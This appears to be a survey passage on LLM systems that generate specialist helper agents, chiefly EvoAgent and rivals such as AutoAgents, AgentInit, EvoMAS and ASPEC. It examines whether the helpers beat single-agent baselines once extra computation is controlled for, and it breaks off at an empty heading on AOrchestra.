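# Language-model systems that generate specialist helper agents, and how to test whether the helpers add anything

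## What these systems are and what they are compared with

Some programs have a large language model write descriptions of specialists for a task, then run each specialist separately and merge their work into one answer. The specialists are usually the same model given different instructions. Researchers treat these programs as a kind of multi-agent system and mostly compare them with the same model working alone.

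In *EVOAGENT*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2025) illustrate their EvoAgent system with a request for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach in March 2022, with a budget of $1,400 and accommodation that takes pets. The model's first plan for day one includes lunch, an attraction and a room, but no transport and no sign that the room allows pets. EvoAgent then has the model describe experts who could improve the plan. An accommodation expert finds an apartment that allows pets but adds no transport. A transport expert adds a flight but keeps the original room. EvoAgent discards a third candidate, a hotel expert, because it duplicates the accommodation expert. The model then merges the versions into a plan with both the flight and the pet-friendly apartment.

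This example illustrates the method but is weak evidence that the experts help. The pets were in the request, so the same model might also have caught the omission on a second look. None of the plans includes a price, so a reader can't tell whether the final one fits the budget.

The whole procedure is a series of model calls. In a *model call*, a program sends the model a prompt, the model generates text, and the call ends. Nothing carries over to the next call unless the program copies it into the next prompt. Prompt and output both consist of *tokens*, units of text about as long as a short word or a piece of a longer one. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, and merging can exceed this limit. Without a step to screen out bad experts, EvoAgent sometimes created an unsuitable one, such as a nutritionist, whose travel plan held so much detail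 about meals that the merging prompt exceeded the context window and EvoAgent produced no final plan.

The *base model* is the language model that attempts the task first. In most of these systems, it also serves as every helper. An *agent* is a language model running with its own instructions and context, and sometimes its own tools, such as web search. A *helper agent* is an agent that the system creates for the task. It usually has a specialist role, and its output goes back to the base model. For example, one helper in EvoAgent is an accommodation expert. Only a short description beginning "You are" makes it an expert, and it receives the same request and information as the base model.

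A *multi-agent system* is one in which at least one model call reads what another agent wrote. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) draws a similar line in its framework for comparing such systems with single agents. The travel planner is a multi-agent system because the merging call reads the helpers' plans. Five separate answers plus a program that counts votes do not qualify, because no call reads anyone else's answer. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a single agent as one model instance in one sequential loop. The agent may use tools and criticise its own work.

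### What one agent can do alone

The plainest baseline is direct answering: the question goes in and the answer comes out, in one call.

Chain-of-thought prompting also takes one call, but the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, elicited these steps by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues just add a line asking for reasons first. On a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, the technique more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models that Wei and colleagues tested. It uses more tokens without adding calls, so the number of calls alone is a poor measure of computation. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, therefore count *thinking tokens*, the tokens a model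 spends on intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer.

The suspicion that a method helps only because it uses more computation predates the multi-agent literature. Wei and colleagues tested for this by having the model print a row of dots before answering, with as many dots as there were characters in the equation it needed. The model did about as well with the dots as when it answered directly, so the written steps seemed to matter. The control is loose, though, because the row of dots is shorter than a reasoning chain in full sentences.

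Self-Refine uses additional calls for revision. In the version in *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes an answer, writes feedback on it, and then rewrites the answer using the feedback. The first draft takes one call and each round of revision takes two, so three rounds take seven calls, or fewer if the model judges that nothing needs fixing. Each rewriting prompt also includes all the earlier drafts and feedback, so the later calls are longer.

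How much this helps depends heavily on the task. GPT-4's score rose from 15 to 45 on writing a sentence that includes up to 30 given concepts, but only from 92.9 to 93.1 on maths. The feedback was the problem in maths, because ChatGPT's comment on its own work was that everything looked good for 94% of the problems.

In self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times independently, with some randomness in how it generates text, and a program picks the most common final answer. Each sample takes one call. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, drew 40 samples per question. On the grade-school maths benchmark, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with a single chain of thought to 74.4%. Jwalapuram and colleagues use self-consistency with five samples as their baseline.

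Voting requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two travel plans are almost never identical, so voting cannot be used for the Myrtle Beach request without some measure of when two plans agree.

Solo Performance Prompting is harder to classify. In *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023) give the model an instruction and two worked examples. The model then names several personas suited to the task and writes a discussion among them. A leading persona drafts an answer, the others criticise it, and the leader revises it, all within one call. Yuan and colleagues describe this as multi-agent collaboration, but by the definition above it is a single agent writing dialogue.

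The method worked fairly well with GPT-4. On a task that asks for a story containing the answers to ten trivia questions, it raised the share of correct answers from 77.0% with direct prompting to 84.7%. GPT-3.5 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model showed no comparable benefit.

### Extra computation or extra agents

A system with helpers uses more computation than any of the one-call methods. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that *n* agents running for *r* rounds make roughly *n* × *r* calls, while a single agent makes one. If the system scores higher, the helpers may have contributed something, or the model may just have had more attempts and more computation.

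Yuan and colleagues' timings show the difficulty. They ran several methods with Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house. The call counts below follow from their published prompts and assume three rounds, as in their main experiments. Each EvoAgent round needs at least three calls, to describe the helper, run it and merge its answer. Screening the description adds a fourth.

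| Method | Model calls per puzzle | Running time (seconds) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 1 | 318 | 50.0 |
| Chain-of-thought | 1 | 443 | 53.0 |
| Solo Performance Prompting | 1 | 648 | 55.5 |
| Self-Refine | 7 | 942 | 53.0 |
| EvoAgent | at least 10 | 1,061 | 67.0 |

EvoAgent beat direct answering by 17 points and took more than three times as long. Self-Refine took nearly as long as EvoAgent but gained only three points, so not every use of the extra time would have produced EvoAgent's gain. But Self-Refine can be a weak baseline. On a word-association game with GPT-3.5, Yuan and colleagues report 46.4 for Self-Refine, which used seven calls, and 76.3 for direct answering, which used one. They did not test self-consistency, the obvious alternative on puzzles where the answer is a house number, so it is unknown whether ten votes would have reached 67%.

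Jwalapuram and colleagues observe that comparisons between multi-agent systems and single agents rarely control for total cost or for the number of calls, retries or sampled answers.

A gain can be divided into two parts. The *scaffolding effect* is the gain that a single agent would also show if given the same extra calls, samples, prompt text or tools. The *coordination effect* is the difference between the system's performance and the best performance those resources can produce when no agent reads another's work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes nearly the same division and calls the first part the compute scaling effect. A system can have a large scaffolding effect and no coordination effect, or a negative one if the agents mislead one another.

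In experiments by Choi and colleagues (2025), which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analysed, a single run averaged 67.0% accuracy across 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. Five agents that read one another's answers and then revised their own averaged 71.5%. A majority vote over the answers those agents gave before reading each other's averaged 74.7%, and took less computation. Voting alone therefore accounts for the whole gain of four and a half points over a single run, and discussion lowered accuracy by about three points.

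In an early test of a system that recruits its own experts, *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a set of programming problems. GPT-4 solved 83.5% with plain chain-of-thought prompting, 87.2% with the full framework and one agent making the decisions, and 89.0% with the framework and a group. About two thirds of the improvement came before a second agent joined the decision. This split is rough, because even the lone agent worked from a description that a separate recruiting agent wrote. On a set of maths problems, the group and plain chain-of-thought prompting both scored 95.2%.

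Despite this evidence, helpers may still add something. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that multi-agent pipelines were more efficient than single-agent baselines when the experimenters chose the best settings for each amount of computation. Tran and Kiela gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require combining several facts, and found that the single agent matched or beat the best multi-agent system at all but the smallest budget. The two studies measure computation differently, and results depend heavily on what a comparison holds equal.

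### From hand-written roles to sub-agents made on demand

In the early systems, people chose the roles. In *CAMEL*, by Li, Hammoud and colleagues, a person picked two roles, such as a Python programmer and a stock trader, and the two agents conversed until the one giving instructions declared the task complete. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, wrote five roles for a simulated software company, from product manager to quality-assurance engineer, and fixed the order in which they pass documents along. Solo Performance Prompting, also from 2023, let the model choose the roles, but only as characters within one call. Systems that recruit separate agents automatically followed within months. In AgentVerse, a "recruiter" agent writes the expert descriptions and can change the group after each evaluation. In *AutoAgents*, by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), a planner drafts a team,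 and two preset observers criticise the team and its plan. Yuan and colleagues objected that people still had to design those pipelines, and built EvoAgent to start from any existing agent and derive helpers from it with prompts modelled on biological evolution. More recent designs create sub-agents while a task is running. In *AOrchestra*, by Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), a coordinating agent does none of the work itself. It creates a sub-agent for each subtask and chooses the sub-agent's instruction, context, tools and model, so the helper may run on a different model from the base model. The sub-agent sees only the context it receives and sends back a short result, along with any files or error messages. *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes the same arrangement and notes that a sub-agent can sift through a lot of irrelevant material without any of it filling the parent agent's context window.

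## How EvoAgent creates helpers and merges their answers

EvoAgent describes, screens, runs and merges helpers in a fixed number of rounds, and the answer after the last round is the output.

Yuan and colleagues choose two numbers in advance. The *population size* (N) is the number of helpers kept in each round, and the number of *iterations* (T) is the number of rounds. Most of their experiments use N = 1 and T = 3, so each request gets three helpers, one after another.

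The EvoAgent paper contains both a formal algorithm and the prompts used to implement it. The two differ in places, and there the prompts are the better guide because they are the text the model receives.

### The prompts, step by step

Each row below is one model call. With one helper per round, the first call happens once and the others repeat in every round.

| Step | What goes into the prompt | What comes out |
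|---|---|---|
| First answer | The request | An answer |
| Crossover and mutation | The request, the current answer, the descriptions of earlier helpers | One new description, beginning "You are" |
| Quality check | The request, the descriptions of helpers already accepted, the new description | A reason, then "Retain" or "Discard" |
| Helper's answer | The helper's description, the request | A second complete answer |
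| Update | The request, the current answer, the helper's description and answer | A revised answer |

The *initial agent*, which gives the first answer, can be any existing agent. On TravelPlanner, the benchmark that the Myrtle Beach request comes from, it is the base model with the benchmark's usual prompt. Each request includes information such as flights, rooms and restaurants, so neither the initial agent nor the helpers have to search.

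In EvoAgent's algorithm, crossover and mutation are separate operations. Crossover updates the skills of the previous round's helpers based on the answers they gave. Mutation then turns the updated helpers into a pool of more than N new candidates that differ from their parents. In the prompts, both operations are instructions within a single call, which returns one description. For crossover, the model must check which skills of the previous experts need improving and update them. For mutation, it must make new experts that are distinct from the previous ones but can still solve the task.

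This call leaves out part of the algorithm. The prompt contains the merged answer but not the individual helpers' answers, so the model cannot identify which earlier expert did badly. The call outputs only a new description, so the earlier ones stay unchanged. The two instructions also conflict, because an improved accommodation expert is still an accommodation expert, and the next call may reject it as a duplicate.

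These two instructions probably played no part in the published results. In a July 2024 preprint, Yuan and colleagues printed a prompt under the same heading, "Crossover and Mutation", that contained neither instruction and only told the model not to create the same experts again. Yet EvoAgent's main TravelPlanner scores are identical to the decimal in both versions of the paper, for all four models. A reworded prompt would almost certainly have changed at least some of them. Yuan and colleagues most likely ran the experiments with the earlier wording and added the two instructions later, though the preprint may instead have printed the prompt incorrectly.

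In the quality check, the model decides whether a new helper duplicates one already selected and whether it could help with the request. The model judges only the helper's description, because the helper has not answered anything yet. According to the body of the paper, selection also requires that a new helper has inherited characteristics from its parents, but the prompt doesn't include this criterion.

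The check may do nothing when each round adds only one helper (N = 1). Yuan and colleagues report identical scores with and without it in that setting, so either the program skipped it or it never changed the outcome. The instructions for their released code are consistent with the program skipping it, since users set the number of rounds but no population size for the puzzles, trivia and image questions. EvoAgent therefore probably never selected helpers from a larger pool in the main experiments.

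The appendix doesn't include the prompt used to get the helper's answer. According to the creation prompt, each expert will get "the same information and query", so the helper presumably receives its description followed by the request. It is unclear whether it also receives the current answer. In a printed example about a trip from Buffalo to Atlanta, the food expert's description refers to the attractions and accommodation "listed in the plan", which suggests that the helper received the plan.

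Yuan and colleagues set every model's *temperature*, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, to 0, so the model always takes the most probable token. A second call with the same prompt would therefore mostly repeat the first answer. If a helper gets only the request and its description, only the description can make its answer different.

The update prompt contains an instruction to refine the current answer and a warning that the expert may be wrong, so the model should decide critically whether to accept the expert's answer or keep its own. The EvoAgent paper's prompt for Self-Refine has almost the same warning. The main difference is that Self-Refine supplies suggestions, while EvoAgent supplies a complete second answer. When a round has several helpers, one variant puts all their answers into a single merging prompt. Two other variants first select one answer to merge, one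 at random and the other by having the model choose the best.

### One round on the Myrtle Beach request

In the Myrtle Beach illustration, two of the three candidates are kept, so N is 2. Yuan and colleagues show only the first day of each plan and a short label for each expert. The remaining details are in the appendix prompts.

The base model's first plan for day one is lunch at a restaurant called Exotic India, a visit to the SkyWheel, and a night in a place listed as Cozy Brooklyn Room.

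The request and this plan then go into the creation prompt. In the first round there are no earlier experts to improve, so the crossover instruction can only be applied to the initial agent. The prompt allows only one description at a time, so it takes three calls to produce the three candidates: an accommodation expert, a transport expert and a hotel expert.

The quality check compares each candidate with those already accepted. The accommodation and transport experts pass, and the hotel expert fails as a duplicate. In the algorithm, this happens before any helper answers, so the hotel expert never writes a plan. If the hotel expert had come first, the accommodation expert would presumably have failed instead, and the check cannot be used to determine which of them would have found the better room.

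The two remaining helpers each write a plan. One changes the room and the other adds the flight. Both also move Exotic India to breakfast and add lunch at Catfish Charlie's, although neither is a food expert. It is hard to attribute the meal changes to their specialisms when both helpers made them, and an ordinary second attempt might have produced them too.

In the last call, the base model combines the two plans and keeps the meals they share. The merged plan includes both the flight and the pet-friendly room. Choosing one helper's plan could not have achieved this, because neither has both. As printed, the merged day still has no dinner.

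This round takes nine calls on top of the first answer: three descriptions, three checks, two plans and one merge. If each round generates N′ candidates, keeps N of them and merges all the answers in one call, T rounds take 1 + T(2N′ + N + 1) calls, including the one for the first answer. Three such rounds would take 28 calls.

With N = 1, as in the main experiments, EvoAgent would create the same two experts in successive rounds. The second creation prompt would contain the accommodation expert's description and a plan that already had the pet-friendly apartment, and the model would have to work out what was still missing. Each new helper can therefore respond to gaps the previous one left. Helpers from the same round cannot do this, because they all start from the same plan.

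### What the printed helpers contributed

Yuan and colleagues print sample helpers, created with GPT-4, for every benchmark. They picked these examples, so the examples show what a helper can add but not how often helpers are useful.

The clearest success is on a question from MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images from many academic subjects. The question shows a planet's elliptical orbit and asks where the Sun could be. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model chose the wrong point. EvoAgent created an astronomer and a mathematician specialising in conic sections, and both chose the right point. The example doesn't include a helper without a specialism, so it is unclear whether the expertise or the second attempt made the difference.

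The printed trivia story has to contain the answers to five questions. The model's description of one helper, a sports historian, answers two of them by identifying Cliff Thorburn as "The Grinder" and Michael Holding as "Whispering Death". Its description of another, a political historian, names Margaret Thatcher, the answer to a third. The model had thus answered three of the five questions before any helper ran. The story also correctly answers the other two, which are about British television and fall outside both specialisms.

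In one word-association puzzle, the model has to pick the three words from a list of 25 that best go with "fruit". Two helpers, a cultural anthropologist and a nutritionist, both pick banana, peach and bowl, which according to the final answer matches the model's initial thoughts. But the anthropologist's reasons are about potassium and dietary fibre, while the nutritionist's are about fertility symbols and Hindu ritual. Either the paper's appendix has the two answers in the wrong order, or the roles had little effect on what the helpers wrote.

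For one of the house puzzles, the description of a logician agent calls for making sure that "all clues are satisfied without contradiction". The logician puts the truck driver in the second house and concludes that the person in boots lives in the first. But according to the clues, two different people, one in boots and one in loafers, live to the left of the truck driver, who must therefore live in the third house or later. The final answer, house one, is still correct, and the benchmark scores only the house number.

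### How it compares with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm

*Crossover*, *mutation* and *selection* come from evolutionary algorithms, a family of search methods that borrow from biology. *Evolutionary Computing* describes the standard loop. A program starts with a population of random candidate solutions and computes the *fitness* of each, an estimate of how good it is. It then selects parents, recombines and mutates them to create offspring, computes the offspring's fitness, and replaces some of the parents with offspring. The loop repeats until a stopping condition is met.

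A language model can take part in this loop without changing it much. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), whose team included Kaitao Song and Xu Tan, who also worked on EvoAgent, used one to improve prompts. In the version closest to a standard genetic algorithm, the model combines two parent prompts into one and then alters the result. A program scores the new prompt on a *development set*, which is a set of examples set aside for comparing prompts. A prompt's probability of becoming a parent is its score divided by the sum of all the scores, so better prompts tend to have more offspring. Each round produces N new prompts, and the best N of the old and new prompts together survive.

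| | EvoPrompt | EvoAgent |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A prompt for a whole type of task | A description of a helper for one request |
| Crossover | Combine two parent prompts | Improve the skills of earlier experts |
| Mutation | Alter the combined prompt | Make the new expert distinct from earlier ones |
| Selection | Score on a development set | A model's judgement of the description |
| Output | The prompt with the best score | The last merged answer |

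EvoAgent has no fitness score because it works on a single request whose right answer it doesn't have, whereas EvoPrompt can test a prompt on many examples before anyone uses it. EvoAgent could still have used partial checks, such as a program that adds up the prices in a travel plan and compares the total with the budget, but nothing in the published algorithm or prompts does this.

EvoAgent doesn't score its answers, so it cannot guarantee that they improve from round to round. This version of EvoPrompt always keeps the best prompt, so its best score on the development set never falls. In EvoAgent, each merged answer replaces the previous one, so if a merge spoils a good plan, later rounds start from the worse one. The only safeguard is a warning in the update prompt that the expert may be wrong.

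The merging step combines answers instead of selecting among them, although Yuan and colleagues compare it to natural selection. EvoAgent's crossover is also looser than the usual kind, since the prompt has no instruction to mix two parents. The procedure is closer to repeated revision, with a new point of view each time, than to a search through a population, especially when N = 1 and there is hardly any population.

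EvoAgent creates new helpers for each request and discards them afterwards, so a transport expert that worked well for the Myrtle Beach trip has no effect on the next one. EvoPrompt's winning prompt, by contrast, can be reused for every later input of the same type. EvoAgent also leaves the model's weights, the numbers set during training, unchanged.

*EvoAgent* describes an agent's role, skills and prompts as things that can evolve, but its published prompts change only the agent's short description. By contrast, *EvoMAS* (2026) evolves whole configurations, including which model each agent runs on and how the agents communicate.

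### Adding helpers to other agents

ScienceWorld is a simulated environment in which an agent carries out science tasks, such as boiling gallium or testing whether a fork conducts electricity, one action at a time. Yuan and colleagues run a full EvoAgent round at every step, with N and T both set to 1 to save computation. The initial agent proposes an action, the model describes one helper, the helper gives its own response, and a merging call produces the action to take.

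A task with 30 steps therefore uses 30 helpers and at least 120 model calls, compared with about 30 calls for the initial agent alone. Each helper is used for only one action, although the printed descriptions cover the whole task. For example, the metallurgist helper is supposed to provide detailed instructions for boiling gallium in a foundry, which would take many actions.

Yuan and colleagues also apply EvoAgent to three frameworks in which several agents already talk to one another. In MetaGPT, they use a debate about whether the United States should do more to fight climate change. They found it dull and repetitive with one debater on each side. EvoAgent adds a labour economist, a geopolitical analyst and a public health expert to the side in favour, and an energy analyst, a risk manager and a "transition strategist" to the side against.

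In CAMEL, where an assistant agent and a user agent converse, EvoAgent creates more assistants. In AutoGen, a framework for group chats among agents, EvoAgent turns a single assistant into several experts, and a manager agent chooses which agent speaks next.

These three cases are only illustrations. The EvoAgent paper states that the extra debaters improved the variety of opinions and the quality of the debate, but it gives no measurements. The diagrams also show no merging step, and the new agents just join the conversation. The frameworks therefore use only EvoAgent's method of creating experts, so the cases are not evidence about whether merging the helpers' answers helps.

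### Where it breaks

When a round creates more than one helper, duplicates become a problem. Yuan and colleagues found that without the quality check, similar helpers made the travel plans worse. Helpers can also become more alike from one round to the next. This happened on the trivia task even with the check, and the gains levelled off after three rounds. The researchers suggest that the task is fairly simple. Five trivia questions may call for only a few useful specialisms.

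The nutritionist whose plan overran the context window appeared in the variant that merges all the helpers' plans at once. With GPT-3.5, three helpers per round and no quality check, this variant delivered a plan for 93.3% of the 180 requests, leaving 12 without one. With the check, it delivered a plan for every request. The paper doesn't report how many of the failures came from overlong prompts.

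The check has no length limit, so it can prevent such failures only indirectly, by removing experts that seem unsuitable. A suitable expert could still write too much. Current models have far larger context windows than GPT-3.5 had, so this failure should be rarer today.

A helper can also be entirely wrong for the task. The expert printed in the appendix for ScienceWorld's fork task is a thermodynamics specialist meant to help measure the temperature of "unknown substance B" with a thermometer, but the task is to sort a fork into one of two boxes. This may be a mix-up in the appendix. If it did happen in a run, the merging call may have been the only chance to ignore the advice, since ScienceWorld also used one helper per round.

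Yuan and colleagues acknowledge three limitations. EvoAgent uses more tokens than a single agent, though they report only running times, so the number of extra tokens is unknown. They compare it with only two other multi-agent frameworks, AgentVerse and AutoAgents. They also did not evaluate the quality of the helpers by hand.

On the last point, the EvoAgent paper adds that the method still improves performance on complex tasks. But higher scores don't establish that the helpers were good specialists. The printed examples include a thermometer expert for a task involving a fork and a logician whose deduction contradicts the clues, which gives some reason to look more closely.

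## Other ways to generate specialists, from role descriptions to equipped sub-agents

An EvoAgent helper differs from the base model only in its short description, so it can add only what that description brings out. Other systems give their helpers more. Ruan and colleagues, who built AOrchestra, describe any agent by four parts, which makes it easy to see what a helper has that the base model lacks:

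- The *instruction* (I) is the current objective and what counts as success.
- The *context* (C) is the information the agent works from, such as notes on what earlier agents found.
- The *tools* (T) are the actions it can take, such as searching the web or running a command.
- The *model* (M) is the language model that does the work.

A new instruction can only redirect what a model already knows, while a document, a search tool or a stronger model can supply something new. But an experimenter could often give the same document or tool to a single agent, and then the gain would be a scaffolding effect.

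### Role descriptions inside a fixed pipeline

AutoAgents, by Chen and colleagues at Peking University and elsewhere, first drafts a team of experts and then has it carry out a plan. A planner agent writes the list of experts and the plan, in which each step has a responsible expert, an input and an expected output. One observer agent checks the list for missing or redundant experts, another checks the plan for gaps, and the planner revises both, for at most three rounds. Each expert gets a profile, a goal, constraints, suggestions and a few tools from a fixed set. Chen and colleagues limit the tools because too many might confuse the expert.

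Another observer then assigns the steps. Either one expert works on a step alone and revises its own output, or several take turns until they agree. The observer also selects the earlier results the next expert needs, so these helpers differ somewhat in context and tools as well as instructions.

AutoAgents experts divide the work, whereas each EvoAgent helper answers the whole request. For the Myrtle Beach trip, one expert might choose the flight and pass the arrival time to the next, so there would be no separate plans to merge. However, a mistake in an early step can spoil the later ones.

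The measured benefit over simpler methods was small. On the trivia-story task with GPT-4, AutoAgents included 85.3% of the answers in ten-question stories and 82.0% in five-question stories. Solo Performance Prompting reached 84.7% and 79.9% with a single call, so the planner, observers and experts together added 0.6 and 2.1 points. When Chen and colleagues removed the observers on 20 of the five-question stories, the score fell from 90% to 87%, a difference of three questions out of 100.

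On 80 open-ended questions, a language-model judge preferred AutoAgents' answers to plain GPT-4's 76.3% of the time, and human volunteers preferred them 62.5% of the time. The volunteers' criteria included the level of detail, which favours a system that writes more.

AgentVerse, built by a separate team of Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, runs in a loop. The recruited experts discuss what to do, one or more of them do it, and an evaluator compares the result with the goal. If the result falls short, the evaluator sends comments to the agent that recruited the experts, which can then change the team. The experts contribute as equals in some tasks, while in others one expert drafts a solution and revises it as the rest review it.

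AgentVerse differs from EvoAgent mainly in its evaluator, which lets it replace an expert based on what the team produced. EvoAgent's quality check is based on the helper's description, before the helper has done anything.

Discussion can also introduce errors. With GPT-3.5, a group did worse than a lone agent in the same framework on two of three tasks, including maths, where it scored 80.8% against 82.4%. In roughly a tenth of the maths errors, an agent had the right answer but gave it up after another agent wrongly criticised it. Chen and colleagues did not see this with GPT-4, although the GPT-4 group still scored below the lone agent in maths, at 95.2% against 96.0%.

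The group looked much stronger on ten tasks that each needed at least two tools, such as a search engine and a code interpreter. It completed nine, while a standalone agent completed three. But in six of its seven failures, the standalone agent stopped before it had met all the stated criteria. An evaluator that told it to keep working might have fixed several of these failures without any experts. Chen and colleagues did not report testing a lone agent with the evaluator on these tasks, so we can't tell whether the gain came from the experts or the evaluator.

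### Choosing a team by relevance and diversity

AutoAgents and EvoAgent both rely on a model to detect when two experts overlap. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentInit* that models do this badly because they tend not to criticise their own output. Their system generates candidates much as AutoAgents does, but then narrows down the possible teams with a calculation.

A planner splits the request into subtasks and describes an agent for each. A formatter rewrites the descriptions in a standard form, and an observer comments on them. After three rounds, a program lists every possible team of one to five agents (31 teams if there are five candidates) and gives each team two scores.

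Both scores use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a small text model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Relevance* is the average similarity between the agents' descriptions and the request. *Diversity* is a measure called the Vendi Score:

D = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the agents' similarity matrix, scaled to add up to 1. The result is roughly the number of truly different agents in the team. For three agents, it ranges from 1 if their descriptions are identical to 3 if they are unrelated.

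The program discards a team if another is at least as good on both scores and better on one. A model then picks from the remaining teams. In the Myrtle Beach example, the program would probably discard a team of accommodation and hotel experts in favor of one with accommodation and transport experts, because the two teams are about equally relevant but the second is more diverse.

This check for duplicates is more systematic than EvoAgent's, but both use only the helpers' descriptions, so neither can detect a helper that sounds suitable but gives bad answers.

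Tian and colleagues put teams from several methods into the same framework, which connects every agent to every other, and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks in general knowledge, maths and programming. The framework replaces EvoAgent's own merging step, so EvoAgent contributes only its experts.

| Method | Qwen2.5-72B (%) | DeepSeek-V3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, chain-of-thought | 89.3 | 91.2 |
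| Team without roles | 89.2 | 91.5 |
| EvoAgent's experts | 89.8 | 92.5 |
| AutoAgents' experts | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| AgentInit's experts | 91.3 | 93.7 |

AgentInit scored highest with both models, by about a point. The differences are small partly because the benchmarks were too easy; on one of them, nearly every method scored 100%. Even the team without roles used about 1.0 million prompt tokens per benchmark, compared with 48,000 for chain-of-thought. Tian and colleagues did not include self-consistency, which could have used some of those extra tokens to generate several answers and take a majority vote.

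### Evolving the whole configuration

*EvoMAS*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, treats the whole team as the thing to improve. A *configuration* lists each agent's prompt, tools and model, and specifies which agents read which others' output. The procedure for each request is as follows:

1. A supervising model picks a few configurations from a pool and adapts them to the request.
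2. The program runs them. A judge model scores each result, and the program subtracts a penalty for tokens and time.
3. The supervising model reads the logs and writes a new configuration. In a mutation, it changes one kind of component, such as the prompts, to fix the main weakness. In a crossover, it takes the connections from one parent and mixes the prompts, models and tools of both.
4. The program runs and scores the new configuration, and repeats the process for a set number of steps.
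5. The best-scoring configuration supplies the answer and joins the pool. A summary of what helped goes into a memory for later requests.

EvoMAS therefore has several features of an evolutionary algorithm that EvoAgent lacks. Every candidate runs before selection, each has a fitness score, and a bad late change can't displace a better earlier configuration. A model assigns the score, and its scoring seems fairly good, since using the correct answers instead raised accuracy by only 1.5 to 3.4 points on three benchmarks. Although EvoMAS can change every part of a configuration, about half of its mutations on reasoning tasks were changes to prompts.

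The paper reports a gain of 10.5 points over EvoAgent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. That comparison is uneven, because EvoMAS could assign any of three models to each agent, while EvoAgent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout. The results with one model for all the agents are more informative:

| Agents' model | Single agent (%) | EvoAgent (%) | EvoMAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
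| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.2 | 48.2 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.8 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 27.4 | 36.7 | 43.0 |

EvoAgent did better than EvoMAS with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but worse with the other two models. On benchmarks of workplace tasks and software repair, EvoMAS did better with all three. The experimenters slightly modified the published EvoAgent for these tests, letting its helpers evolve from one question to the next.

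EvoMAS also had help from a stronger model, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its configurations by default. This mattered on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real issues from GitHub projects. Given a free choice of models for its agents, EvoMAS fixed 63.8% of the issues with Claude Sonnet 4 as the supervisor and 56.4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B also fixed 56.4%. *EvoMAS* gives 50.2% as the best competing score in its comparison of supervisors, even though its main table includes the single agent's 56.4%.

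EvoMAS also builds on existing work, starting with a pool of systems that people designed, such as peer review, debate and majority voting. On a smaller version of the reasoning benchmark, it scored 47.6% with that pool and 33.5% with an empty one, after the same number of steps. Much of its performance therefore depends on those designs.

### Specialists that keep their experience

EvoMAS saves teams that worked. ASPEC, the system described in *Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems* (Vu, Ayyanar and colleagues, 2026), instead saves individual specialists and lets each one build up a memory. "Stateful" means that something carries over from one question to the next. ASPEC needs a set of training questions with known answers.

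In the discovery stage, a model called the Architect works through training questions and assembles a team for each. It can create a specialist by adding an identity and some working principles to a basic method such as chain-of-thought. Each time, it drafts three versions and a judge model chooses one. It can also combine two specialists into a new one. Once there are ten specialists, the Architect must combine or remove some before creating more.

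The program then cuts the pool to five specialists. It groups those with similar descriptions and looks for high average scores across different groups, so that the final five aren't all similar physicists.

Next, the five remaining specialists answer more training questions and write reflections on how they did. When a new question arrives, the program finds the most relevant entries in each specialist's own memory and adds them to that specialist's prompt.

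After training, the pool stays fixed. A small neural network decides for each question whether to keep the current team or call the Architect to assemble another. Keeping the team saves the many tokens the Architect would use.

An ASPEC specialist has notes from earlier questions, which give it context that the base model lacks, whereas an EvoAgent helper has no history. ASPEC also selects specialists by how well they answered, which EvoAgent cannot do.

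Vu and colleagues tested the system with Gemini 2.0 Flash on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens (millions) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 57.1 | 3.8 | $0.85 |
| EvoAgent | 61.8 | 7.1 | $1.45 |
| ASPEC, after training | 62.8 | 3.2 | $0.88 |

ASPEC's saving in tokens is more impressive than its gain in accuracy. It used less than half as many as EvoAgent, and its training took only another 2.4 million tokens and $1.38. At these prices, the training would pay for itself after two to three test sets of this size. ASPEC's one-point lead over EvoAgent is small, and Vu and colleagues elsewhere give EvoAgent's score on the same benchmark as 61.5%. EvoAgent itself beat self-consistency here by more than four points, though it used nearly twice the tokens.

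Without the memories, ASPEC scored 61.4%, which was 1.4 points lower than with them. Without any specialists, it scored 57.4%, and the cost rose to $2.26 because the Architect used larger teams of generalists to compensate.

It is less clear that the specialists learn their subjects. Vu and colleagues also tried using only specialists trained on a different benchmark, such as maths specialists for programming problems, and these did as well as the full system or slightly better. Vu and colleagues think the specialists learn broad reasoning strategies, which fits the result but makes "specialist" a slightly misleading name.

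### AOrchestra

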